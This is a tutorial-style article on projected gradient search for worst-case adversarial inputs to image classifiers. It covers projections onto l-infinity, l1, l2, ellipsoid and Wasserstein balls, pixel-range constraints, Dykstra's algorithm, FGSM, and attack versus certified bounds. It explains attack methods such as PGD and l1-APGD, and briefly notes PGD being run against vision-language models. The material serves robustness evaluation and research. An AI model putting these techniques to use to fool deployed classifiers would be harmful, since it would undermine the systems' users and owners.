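# Projected gradient search for worst-case inputs: projections onto norm and Wasserstein balls, and comparison with random sampling

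## What is a worst-case search, and why does it need a projection?

A worst-case search measures how badly a model can do when someone alters its input slightly. It starts from an ordinary input, limits how far the altered version may differ from it, and looks within that limit for the version that gives the model the largest error. Researchers run such searches mostly on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph, because a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can flip the label without a person noticing. The most common method is projected gradient ascent, which changes the input step by step in a direction that raises the error. Whenever a step overshoots the limit, the method applies a projection, which moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.

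### The set and the loss

The running example is an image classifier whose input is a small colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32. The photograph is represented as a list of 3,072 numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. This list is the nominal input, x₀. The classifier returns a probability for each label, and a loss function turns those probabilities into one number that measures how wrong the answer is. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives 10%.

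The inputs that the search may choose from form the uncertainty set, S. The worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in it:

worst-case loss = max L(x) over all x in S

Most work on images uses a norm ball for S. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, here the changes to the pixels. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. If one pixel goes up by 0.3 and another goes down by 0.4, the change has size 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity. The norm ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every image whose difference from x₀ has size at most ε. For an image with only two pixels, the ball is a diamond in l1, a disc in l2 and a square in l-infinity. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. An l-infinity ball lets every pixel change by up to ε at once, whereas an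 l1 ball limits the total change across all pixels to ε.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls a classifier locally robust at x₀ when it labels every image in the l-infinity ball around x₀ correctly. If the worst-case loss over the ball is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is locally robust at x₀.

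There are too many possible images to check them all. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers is a whole brightness level from 0 to 255 and may move by up to 8 levels either way. Each number can then take up to 17 values, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

### The loop, and two steps by hand

The gradient makes a search feasible. It lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. For a neural network, one backward pass computes all these rates. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase (in the ordinary l2 sense), so a small step along it raises the loss unless the rates are all zero.

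But the gradient carries no information about the limits of S. Followed freely it leads out of the ball, and soon to images that are no longer small alterations of anything. The projection, P, deals with this: it sends a point outside S to the nearest point of S and leaves a point inside S where it is. "Nearest" needs a distance, and unless someone states another it means straight-line distance. With a step size α, the loop is:

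xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α × gradient of L at xₜ )

The search starts at x₀ or at a random point in the ball, repeats this update a set number of times, and returns the most damaging point it found. Some variants change the step. For example, many attacks on images use only the signs of the slopes. The order of operations stays the same.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, let S be the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and let the loss, measured relative to its value at the nominal input, be

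L(a, b) = 2a + 5b + 10ab

The slopes are 2 + 10b for the first pixel and 5 + 10a for the second. Take a step size of 0.1.

The search starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (2, 5), so the first step moves it to (0.2, 0.5). This point is 0.54 from the centre, inside the disc, so the projection does not change it. The loss rises from 0 to 3.9.

The second step starts at (0.2, 0.5), where the gradient is (7, 7), and lands on (0.9, 1.2). The loss there is 18.6, but the point is 1.5 from the centre, so it isn't permitted. The nearest point of the disc is on the same ray from the centre, at distance 1. Dividing both coordinates by 1.5 gives that point, (0.6, 0.8), where the loss is 10.0.

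The projection removed almost half of the apparent loss, but the remaining loss was still well above 3.9. The true maximum over the disc is about 10.04, at roughly (0.64, 0.76), and further steps would move slowly towards it along the edge.

In this example the projection took one division. The loop projects at every step, so the method is practical only when the projection is quick to compute. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes the same scheme for road traffic, where the only constraint is that no route may carry a negative flow, and projection means setting any negative flow to zero. It also notes that, in general, projections are not easy to compute.

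The method is much older than its use on neural networks. Goldstein (1964), in *Convex programming in Hilbert space*, proposed it for minimising a smooth function over a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Levitin and Polyak proposed it independently a year later, according to Bertsekas (1976), in *On the Goldstein-Levitin-Polyak Gradient Projection Method*, who judged it to be limited in effect to simple sets such as boxes and spheres. Rosen's "gradient projection" is a different procedure, which projects the direction of travel onto the surface of the constraints, whereas Goldstein's method projects the point (*GPGCD*, 2012). The attack on image classifiers developed separately. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated a known one-step attack in steps of a single brightness level and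 clipped every pixel back into its allowed range after each step. They named this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised it as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss, which is why the attack is called "descent" although it seeks to increase the loss. They restarted it from many random points in the ball and used it to train a network to have the smallest possible worst-case loss, a type of formulation that they trace back to Abraham Wald. PGD is still used as a test. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran it on the image input of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures.

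### Measuring change by movement

Norms compare two images pixel by pixel, regardless of where the pixels are. The Wasserstein distance also depends on position. It treats brightness as mass, scaled to add up to 1 in each image, that can be moved between pixels. Each move counts as the amount of mass times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one image into the other.

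Three bins in a row, one unit apart, hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the mass. Moving 0.1 from the first bin to the second gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the original. Moving 0.1 from the first bin to the third gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the original. The two changes have the same size in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, because in both cases one bin loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1.

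A transport plan records such a move in full. This is the plan for the second case:

| | to bin 1 | to bin 2 | to bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from bin 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| from bin 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| from bin 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rows add up to the starting heap and the columns to the target. Other plans also reach the target, but some move more than they need to. For example, carrying 0.2 from the first bin to the third and 0.1 back gives a total of 0.6 when each amount is multiplied by the distance it moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such total among all plans that reach the target. Finding the plan with the smallest total is itself an optimisation problem, so projecting onto a Wasserstein ball is much harder than projecting onto a disc, which took one division.

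*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses a six-pixel image to show how much Wasserstein and l-infinity distances can differ. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, because all the mass moves a short way, but the largest possible change in l-infinity distance, because pixels change from one extreme value to the other. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in l-infinity distance but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass must move across half the image.

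Researchers use Wasserstein balls in two different ways. Wong and colleagues put a ball around each image. The bins are pixels, the mass is brightness, and the search looks for a rearrangement of the brightness that raises the loss. Others, including Sinha and colleagues in 2018, put one ball around the whole data distribution. Each bin is then a complete input, the mass is probability, and the search looks for a population of inputs on which the average loss is high.

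The three bins can represent pixels in one picture whose light shifts to the right, or kinds of input in a population. In the population, the three kinds have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a tenth of all cases change from the first kind to the third. This second reading also requires choosing a distance between inputs, and a norm often works.

The two uses also limit movement differently. A ball around each input limits how far that input can move, regardless of how far the others move. A single ball around the population limits the average movement. With a radius of 0.1, every input can move by 0.1, or a tenth of them can move by 1 while the rest stay put. A worst-case search over distributions can therefore use all the allowed movement on the few inputs where it does the most harm.

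### Why the answer is only a lower bound

A search over any set ends by reporting a permitted point and its loss. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all permitted points. Searching longer still gives only a lower bound, unless the search covers the entire set or comes with a separate proof.

In the two-pixel example, the search can get stuck well below the true maximum. At (−0.8, −0.6), on the edge of the disc, the gradient is (−4, −3), which points straight outwards, so the projection returns each step to where it began. A search that starts there stays there and reports a loss of 0.2, when the true maximum is about 10.04. Bertsekas proved that, for a smooth function and suitable step sizes, any point the iteration settles to is stationary, meaning that no permitted direction improves on it to first order. This result does not rule out the failure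 here, because (−0.8, −0.6) is stationary. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

A certificate is a proof that the loss does not exceed a certain value anywhere in the set, which makes that value an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation finds such a bound with little computation. It works out, layer by layer, a range containing every value that each unit of the network could take for any permitted input. These ranges tend to be too wide, so the bound is often far above the true worst case, but never below it. Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and hard cases often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget. *Certified Training* (2022) computed the exact worst case for 100 test images and found that, as expected, attacks underestimated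 it and interval bounds overestimated it.

For accuracy, the bounds swap direction. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can miss vulnerable images, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both for a network trained with certification in mind, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs with an l-infinity radius of 2/255. The network classifies 81.59% of unaltered images correctly and 70.62% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and a verifier certifies 64.43%. Its true worst-case accuracy at that radius is therefore between 64.43% and 70.62%.

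The bracket is sometimes wider. De Palma also trained a network on attacked images alone. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes for each image, certified only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. For most of the others, the attack found no damaging neighbour and the verifier couldn't rule one out. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter that accompanies Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, reports a similar gap on handwritten digits. For a network trained against PGD, the attack produces an error rate of 2.8%, while the interval bound allows an error rate of up to 100%. For a second network, trained to keep the interval bound low, the attack produces an error rate of 7.79% and the bound guarantees at most 9.67%.

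Whether an estimate of the worst-case loss is too low or too high matters most when someone uses it to choose or train a model. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a lower bound on this loss looks best where it is loosest. A model on which the search fails gets a low loss, so an optimiser that minimises the bound can drift towards such models. A loose upper bound makes a model look worse than it is, so the optimiser tends to avoid that model.

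## Which norm balls have a closed-form projection?

The l-infinity, l2 and l1 balls have closed-form projections. The l-infinity projection is a clip, the l2 projection is a division, and the l1 projection is a sort followed by a subtraction. Most other sets need a numerical search every time a step leaves the set, and an attack may project a hundred times or more for each image. Pixel values must also stay between black and white, and this limit interacts with the ball.

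It is easiest to measure everything from the nominal input. Let v be the change that a step proposes, a list of n numbers, and let ε be the radius. The projection is the permitted change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(v₁ − δ₁)² + (v₂ − δ₂)² + … + (vₙ − δₙ)²

This is the squared straight-line distance, whichever norm defines the ball.

### Clipping and rescaling

Projection onto the l-infinity ball of radius ε leaves each coordinate vᵢ of the change as it is if it lies between −ε and ε, and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. Each coordinate can be projected separately because its limits don't depend on the others and the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. With a radius of 0.03, the change (0.05, −0.01, −0.2) becomes (0.03, −0.01, −0.03).

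The l2 ball ties the coordinates together, but it is round, and that makes up for it. Write ‖v‖ for the length of v. By the triangle inequality, no point of the ball can be closer to v than ‖v‖ − ε. Shrinking v to length ε, without turning it, gives a point at exactly that distance, so this point is the projection:

δ = v × ε / ‖v‖ whenever ‖v‖ is greater than ε

This was the division by 1.5 in the two-pixel example. Combettes and Pokutta (2021) give both formulas in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* and state that each takes a number of operations proportional to n.

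### The l1 ball: sort, then subtract

The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, so the limit applies to them jointly. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived the projection from the optimality conditions in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (2008). They wanted it for training models with few non-zero weights, but the same projection applies to changes to pixels.

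No coordinate of the nearest point has the opposite sign to the corresponding coordinate of v, because setting it to zero would reduce both the norm and the distance to v. We can therefore work with the absolute values of v and restore the signs at the end. If v lies outside the ball, the absolute values of the nearest point's coordinates add up to exactly ε.

What remains is to minimise half the squared distance subject to δ₁ + … + δₙ = ε, with no δᵢ below zero. Attach a multiplier θ to the budget and set the derivative for each coordinate to zero. For every coordinate that ends above zero, this gives

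δᵢ − vᵢ + θ = 0

so each of them loses the same amount, θ. There is a way to see this without calculus. Cutting a coordinate by c adds c² to the squared distance, and two equal cuts add less than two unequal cuts with the same total. A coordinate smaller than θ cannot lose that much, so it drops to zero. The whole projection is then

δᵢ = max(vᵢ − θ, 0)

The only unknown is θ, and sorting finds it. If the j largest coordinates stay above zero, their sum minus j × θ must equal ε, which gives

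θ = (sum of the j largest − ε) / j

The right j is the largest one for which the j-th coordinate is still greater than the θ calculated from it.

The point v = (3, 2, 0.5) lies outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 3 because its coordinates add up to 5.5. If all three coordinates stayed positive, the threshold θ would be (5.5 − 3)/3, or about 0.83. The last coordinate is smaller than that, so it becomes zero. With only the first two coordinates, θ is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is smaller than both. Subtracting 1 from each gives the projection (2, 1, 0), at distance √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5 from v.

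The tempting shortcut is to rescale, as for l2. Multiplying v by 3/5.5 gives about (1.64, 1.09, 0.27), whose coordinates also add up to 3. This point is permitted, but it lies at a distance of about 1.65, so it is not the projection. (In l1 distance the two points are equally far from v, at 2.5 each, which is why it matters to say which distance "nearest" refers to.)

Rescaling a point onto the l1 ball instead of projecting it can stop the ascent short of the maximum, even though both methods respect the budget. Suppose the loss is 2a + b, where a and b are the changes to two pixels, the l1 radius is 3 and the step size is 1. The gradient is always (2, 1), and the maximum over the ball is 6, at (3, 0). From the nominal input, the first step reaches (2, 1), on the edge of the ball, with a loss of 5. The next step leads to (4, 2), outside the ball. Rescaling returns it to (2, 1), so the search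 is stuck there. Projection subtracts 1.5 from each coordinate and gives (2.5, 0.5), with a loss of 5.5. One more step and projection give (3, 0), where the search stays. Rescaling falls short because it preserves the proportions of a change, whereas the maximum of a linear loss over an l1 ball usually puts the whole budget on one coordinate.

Most of the exact method's running time goes to sorting, which takes on the order of n log n operations. For the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph, that is roughly 36,000 comparisons, far less work than a backward pass through a typical image classifier. Duchi and colleagues also gave a faster version that avoids the sort. It picks a coordinate at random, splits the others into larger and smaller, and uses the sum of the larger ones to decide which group contains the cut-off. It then discards the other group and repeats. The expected number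 of operations is proportional to n. A third version handles a point that was in the ball before k of its coordinates changed. It keeps the coordinates in a balanced tree and needs on the order of k log n operations. This suited their text data, which had two million possible features and about a thousand in each document.

Liu and Ye (2009), in *Efficient Euclidean Projections in Linear Time*, found the same threshold by bisection. The total that remains after subtracting θ falls as θ rises, and its graph consists of straight pieces with a bend at each |vᵢ|. The right θ is where this total equals ε. Bisection repeatedly halves an interval around that θ until the interval is small enough. The l1 projection counts as closed form because the pieces are straight, so once the sort has identified the right piece, θ is the solution of one linear equation.

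Duchi and colleagues trace the idea to Gafni and Bertsekas in 1984, and say that Crammer and Singer rediscovered it in 2002 and Hazan in 2006.

### The simplex

Several of those papers were about the probability simplex, the set of lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The l1 method already includes this projection, since it reduces the problem to non-negative coordinates with a fixed total. The only difference is that a point whose total is less than 1 must also move, so θ can be negative.

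Suppose the population has three kinds of input in shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an uphill step on the average loss moves them to (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), which adds up to 1.5. The threshold is 0.2, and the projection gives shares of (0.3, 0, 0.7). If the step had moved them to (0.5, 0.2, 0) instead, the threshold would be −0.1 and the projection would add 0.1 to every share, giving (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this projection to attack several classifiers at once. Each classifier has a weight, and the weights together form a point on the simplex. The attack alternates between projected steps on the image and on the weights. The steps on the weights shift weight to the classifiers that are hardest to fool.

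### Where the formulas stop

An ellipsoid looks like a small change from the l2 ball. It could, for instance, allow larger changes in busy parts of an image than in a clear sky. Give coordinate i its own half-width rᵢ, so that the permitted changes satisfy

δ₁²/r₁² + … + δₙ²/rₙ² ≤ 1

The same multiplier argument gives δᵢ = vᵢ × rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + λ), where λ is the only unknown. Every coordinate shrinks as λ rises, so exactly one value of λ puts the point on the surface. But the equation for λ has a different denominator for each different half-width. Clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of different half-widths, and no general formula solves it. A one-dimensional search, such as bisection or Newton's method, finds λ instead.

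For half-widths of 2 and 1 and the point (1.5, 1.6), the left side of the constraint is 3.12 at λ = 0, which is too large, and 0.53 at λ = 2, which is too small. The midpoint, λ = 1, happens to give exactly 1, so the projection is (1.2, 0.8), at a distance of 0.85 from the original point. Rescaling the point instead gives about (0.85, 0.91), at a distance of 0.95. If the ellipsoid's axes do not line up with the pixels, one must first rotate to those axes, and for thousands of pixels that can take more computation than the search for λ.

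For a general lp norm, which adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root, the situation is worse. For p strictly between 1 and infinity the condition on each coordinate, taken as positive, is

δᵢ + λ × p × δᵢ^(p−1) = vᵢ

For most values of p, this equation has no closed-form solution for δᵢ, even when λ is known. Combettes and Pokutta knew of no projection method specific to these balls, except for p = 2, so they adapted a general one. Each round finds a half-space that contains the whole ball, then moves to the point nearest to v that lies in both this half-space and a second one summarizing the earlier rounds. That point has a closed form, and a round takes about as much computation as a clip. However, the guaranteed error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times as many rounds.

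They also cover the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions). The projection applies the l1 method to the singular values. The subtraction is fast, but computing all the singular values of an m by n matrix takes time proportional to m × n × min(m, n).

The l0 set contains every change that alters at most k coordinates, by any amount. It is not a ball of a true norm, and it is not convex. When k = 1, changing only the first pixel is permitted, and so is changing only the second, but the point halfway between those two changes alters both pixels and is not permitted. The projection still has a closed form. Setting coordinate i to zero adds vᵢ² to the squared distance, so the nearest point keeps the k changes that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. This is exact, though ties can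 make several points equally near. However, Bertsekas's result on where the ascent settles does not cover this set, because it assumes convexity.

### The valid pixel range

Most attacks use a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can brighten by at most 0.1, whatever the ball's radius. The uncertainty set is therefore only the part of the ball that lies inside the box of valid images.

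Requiring brightness to stay between 0 and 1 barely changes the l-infinity projection. The l-infinity ball is a box aligned with the box of valid brightness values, so their intersection is also a box. The exact projection clips the change to each pixel i to the range from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ), where xᵢ is the pixel's original brightness.

For the other norms, early attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped the image to the valid range. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls this the "lazy" scheme. The result always stays within the norm budget, because the clean image lies in the valid range and clipping a pixel that has gone past 0 or 1 therefore moves it closer to its original value. This argument works pixel by pixel and does not carry over to a Wasserstein budget.

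Projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping to the valid brightness range gives a permitted change, but not always the one nearest to the proposed step. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.5, the maximum brightness is 1, and the l1 radius is 0.4. A step proposes to brighten them by 0.5 and 0.3. The l1 projection subtracts 0.2 from each increase, which gives (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can brighten by only 0.1, so clipping gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses half the allowed l1 change. The change (0.1, 0.3) is also permitted, uses the full amount and is nearer to the proposal, at a distance of 0.40 instead of 0.45. The projection reduced the second pixel's increase to make room for an increase in the first that clipping then removed.

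The exact projection puts the clip and the threshold in one formula and then chooses the threshold λ so that the clipped changes, and not the unclipped ones, meet the budget:

δᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) × max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0) ), with limits −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ

In the example, λ is 0 because clipping alone brings the total down to 0.4. In general, the total still falls piecewise linearly as λ rises, now with up to two bends for each pixel, one where the pixel leaves its limit and one where it reaches zero. Sorting the bends again gives the exact answer. Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, had already solved this problem for sparse learning. Their method takes time proportional to n even in the worst case, and it projected a list of a million numbers in about 0.22 seconds. Wang and colleagues derived the formula again for attacks on images.

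Wang and colleagues treated l2 in the same way. The exact projection divides every coordinate by the same number and then clips, with the divisor chosen so that the clipped change has length ε. Suppose the proposed change is (0.4, 0.3), the radius is 0.25 and the first pixel can change by at most 0.15. Dividing by 2 to meet the radius and then clipping gives (0.15, 0.15). Dividing by 1.5 instead and then clipping gives (0.15, 0.2), which has length exactly 0.25 and is nearer to the proposed change. Wang and colleagues called their solution closed form but found the divisor by bisection. Sorting the divisors at which coordinates start or stop being clipped would also work, because between two neighbouring values the equation involves only the square of the unknown divisor.

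For the l0 set, the valid pixel range affects which pixels the projection keeps. Suppose only one pixel may change, and a step proposes changing one pixel by 0.9, though it has room for only 0.1, and another by 0.5, which fits within its range. Keeping the larger change and clipping it leaves a squared distance of 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89, while keeping the smaller one leaves 0.9² = 0.81. The exact projection therefore ranks pixels by how much keeping each one reduces the squared distance after clipping. An earlier paper by Croce and Hein, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies this rule to colour images, where a pixel counts once even if all three of its colours change.

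### What exact projection gained

The valid range matters most for l1, because l1 radii are large. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, used a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with the usual 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. An l1 radius of 12 allows a search to change a dozen colour values from 0 to 1, so a search that concentrates its changes repeatedly hits the limits of the range.

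The lazy point is provably never further from the clean image, in l1 distance, than the exact projection, and under mild conditions it is strictly closer. The lazy scheme therefore prevents the search from reaching part of the uncertainty set. In a simulation with random images and random steps, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, while the lazy one landed far inside it when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates. SLIDE, an l1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, is well within that range, since it changes about 31 of the 3,072 coordinates at each step.

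Croce and Hein then ran SLIDE, another existing l1 attack and their own new attack, l1-APGD, with each kind of projection, on 1,000 test images and two classifiers. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for the two existing attacks and large for l1-APGD. In their larger comparison, which ran each attack for 100 steps on twelve classifiers, l1-APGD gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on eleven of them, by between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points. On one classifier, 27.1% of images were still classified correctly after l1-APGD, compared with 32.3% after SLIDE. The gap cannot be attributed to the projection alone, because l1-APGD also adapts its steps and begins its search in larger balls. They also found that a random search for l1 performed poorly when it clipped its proposals and better when it projected them exactly.

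Leaving a limit out of an attack's search and enforcing it only at the end has a much larger effect. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a third limit to the l1 ball and the pixel range, a cap on how much any one coordinate may change. The cap only narrows the limits in the clip, so the same formula applies, and they found λ by bisection. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with an l1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, they either ran the attack without the cap and clipped the finished change, or projected onto the full set after every step. With clipping at the end, l1-APGD fooled the classifier on 46.7% of the images, and projecting at every step raised this by 45 points. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, the rate was 3.8% with clipping and 88 points higher with projection. Clipping at the end discards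 most of a concentrated change, whereas a search that meets the cap at every step can spread the budget over other pixels.

Success rates like these can understate the true worst case. In their tests on one ImageNet classifier, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap cannot raise the true worst-case loss, and the uncapped search missed many damaging changes. Shirian and colleagues attribute such cases to the limited number of steps. In a separate test on another ImageNet classifier, running l1-APGD five times instead of once halved a similar gap, from 4 points to 2.

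### Dykstra's algorithm for intersections

The combined formulas work because each coordinate contributes a separate term to the budget, so a single multiplier is enough. Other combinations, such as a tilted ellipsoid with the pixel range, have no such shortcut. If each set is convex and has its own projection, Dykstra's algorithm can still find the nearest point in their intersection.

The naive approach is to project onto one set, then onto the other, and repeat. This leads to a point in both sets if one exists, but not necessarily to the one nearest the proposal. In the l1 example, the procedure stops after one round at (0.1, 0.1), which satisfies both limits, although (0.1, 0.3) also does and is nearer.

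Dykstra's algorithm keeps a record of what each projection removed. Before projecting onto a set again, it adds back what that set's projection took away the last time. If a correction has become unnecessary because of the other set, the algorithm can then undo it. Take the same example, with the l1 ball of radius 0.4 and a pixel range that leaves the first pixel room for 0.1. The first l1 projection removes (0.2, 0.2), and the clip then removes (0.2, 0). In the second round the algorithm adds (0.2, 0.2) back to (0.1, 0.1) and projects (0.3, 0.3) onto the l1 ball, which gives (0.2, 0.2). It adds back the (0.2, 0) that the clip removed, clips (0.4, 0.2), and arrives at (0.1, 0.2). The rounds continue like this:

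| Round | After the l1 projection | After the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.25) |
| 4 | (0.125, 0.275) | (0.1, 0.275) |

Each round halves the remaining distance to (0.1, 0.3), the exact projection.

Boyle and Dykstra proved that the algorithm's points converge to the projection, but their theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the algorithm finishes in finitely many steps, and shows, using a line and a square, that it can stall for an arbitrarily long time. During a stall the point stays where it is while the stored corrections slowly change, so a program that stops when the point stops moving can return a wrong answer. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (2025) gives a fix for polyhedral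 sets, which have flat faces. It detects a stall, calculates what the corrections will be at the end of it and jumps there in one step that takes little computation. The algorithm then continues exactly as it would have without the jump. The fix does not yet cover curved sets such as the l2 ball or an ellipsoid. Even with it, the points can move away from the projection for a while before they approach it, so if an attack allows only a few rounds for each projection, the last round may not give the best point.

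## How is each step chosen, and when is no projection needed?

The direction and length of each step are chosen separately from the projection. When the loss is close to linear, the right step goes straight to the maximum, so no projection is needed.

### The steepest step under each norm

Close to the current input the loss is almost linear. If g is the gradient, a small change δ raises the loss by about

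g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The steepest step is the change of size α that makes this sum largest, so it depends on the norm used to measure size. For example, two pixels might have slopes 3 and −4.

In the l-infinity norm, each pixel may change by up to α regardless of the other pixels, so each changes by the full α in the direction that raises the loss. In the l2 norm, the loss rises, to first order, by the length of the gradient times the length of the change times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best change points along the gradient. In the l1 norm, the limit α applies to the total change across all pixels, and each unit of change in pixel i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step changes only the pixel with the steepest slope.

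| Norm limiting the step | Steepest step | For slopes 3 and −4 | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | α × sign of each slope | (α, −α) | 7α |
| l2 | α × g / length of g | (0.6α, −0.8α) | 5α |
| l1 | α on the steepest coordinate | (0, −α) | 4α |

The factors 7, 5 and 4 are the dual norms of the gradient. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual.

For any other lp norm with p above 1, set q = p/(p − 1). The steepest step is

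δᵢ = α × sign(gᵢ) × |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

and the loss rises by α × ‖g‖_q. With p = 3, for instance, each pixel moves in proportion to the square root of its slope. These are the balls for which Combettes and Pokutta needed an iterative projection, yet the best linear step has a formula.

Textbook projected ascent adds the gradient itself. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* that the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues instead takes the steepest step in the l-infinity norm. This helps when the classifier is very confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is then tiny. A raw gradient step would hardly change the input, while a sign step still moves every pixel by α, provided the slopes have not been rounded to zero. In the l1 norm, the steepest step changes only one colour value at a time, which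 is slow, so SLIDE changes about 31 values at each step as a compromise.

### One step on a linear loss

If the loss is exactly linear, the approximation holds across the whole ball, and

worst-case loss = L(x₀) + ε × dual norm of g

A single steepest step of size ε from the nominal input reaches this maximum. The step ends on the edge of the ball, so no projection is needed. Projected ascent took three steps in the earlier example with loss 2a + b and an l1 radius of 3. The formula puts the whole budget on the first pixel and gives 3 × 2 = 6 in one step.

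Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as linear around x₀ and spends the whole l-infinity radius in one step:

x = x₀ + ε × sign(g)

This takes one backward pass. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the l2 version, which divides the gradient by its length, as Fast Gradient L2.

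FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which chooses between two labels from a weighted sum of the pixels. The loss rises whenever the score for the correct label falls, and within the ball that score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the fall FGSM produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with a radius of 0.25. With ten labels, FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the worst case even for a linear classifier, because the change that most favours one wrong label is usually not the change that most favours another.

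The formula also shows why small changes to the input can change the score so much. If the n weights have average size m, the score can shift by up to ε × m × n. For 3,072 colour values and a radius of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

FGSM also made an ordinary neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at the same radius of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks built from linear pieces and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The attack can still succeed because it only has to raise the loss enough to flip the label, which is easier than finding the worst-case loss.

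### How far off the linear step can be

In the two-pixel example with loss 2a + 5b + 10ab on a disc of radius 1, the gradient at the centre is (2, 5). Its length is 5.39, so the linear formula predicts a worst-case loss of 5.39. The step lands on (0.37, 0.93), where the loss is actually 8.83, and the true maximum is about 10.04. The step therefore reaches about 88% of the maximum, even though the predicted loss was far too low.

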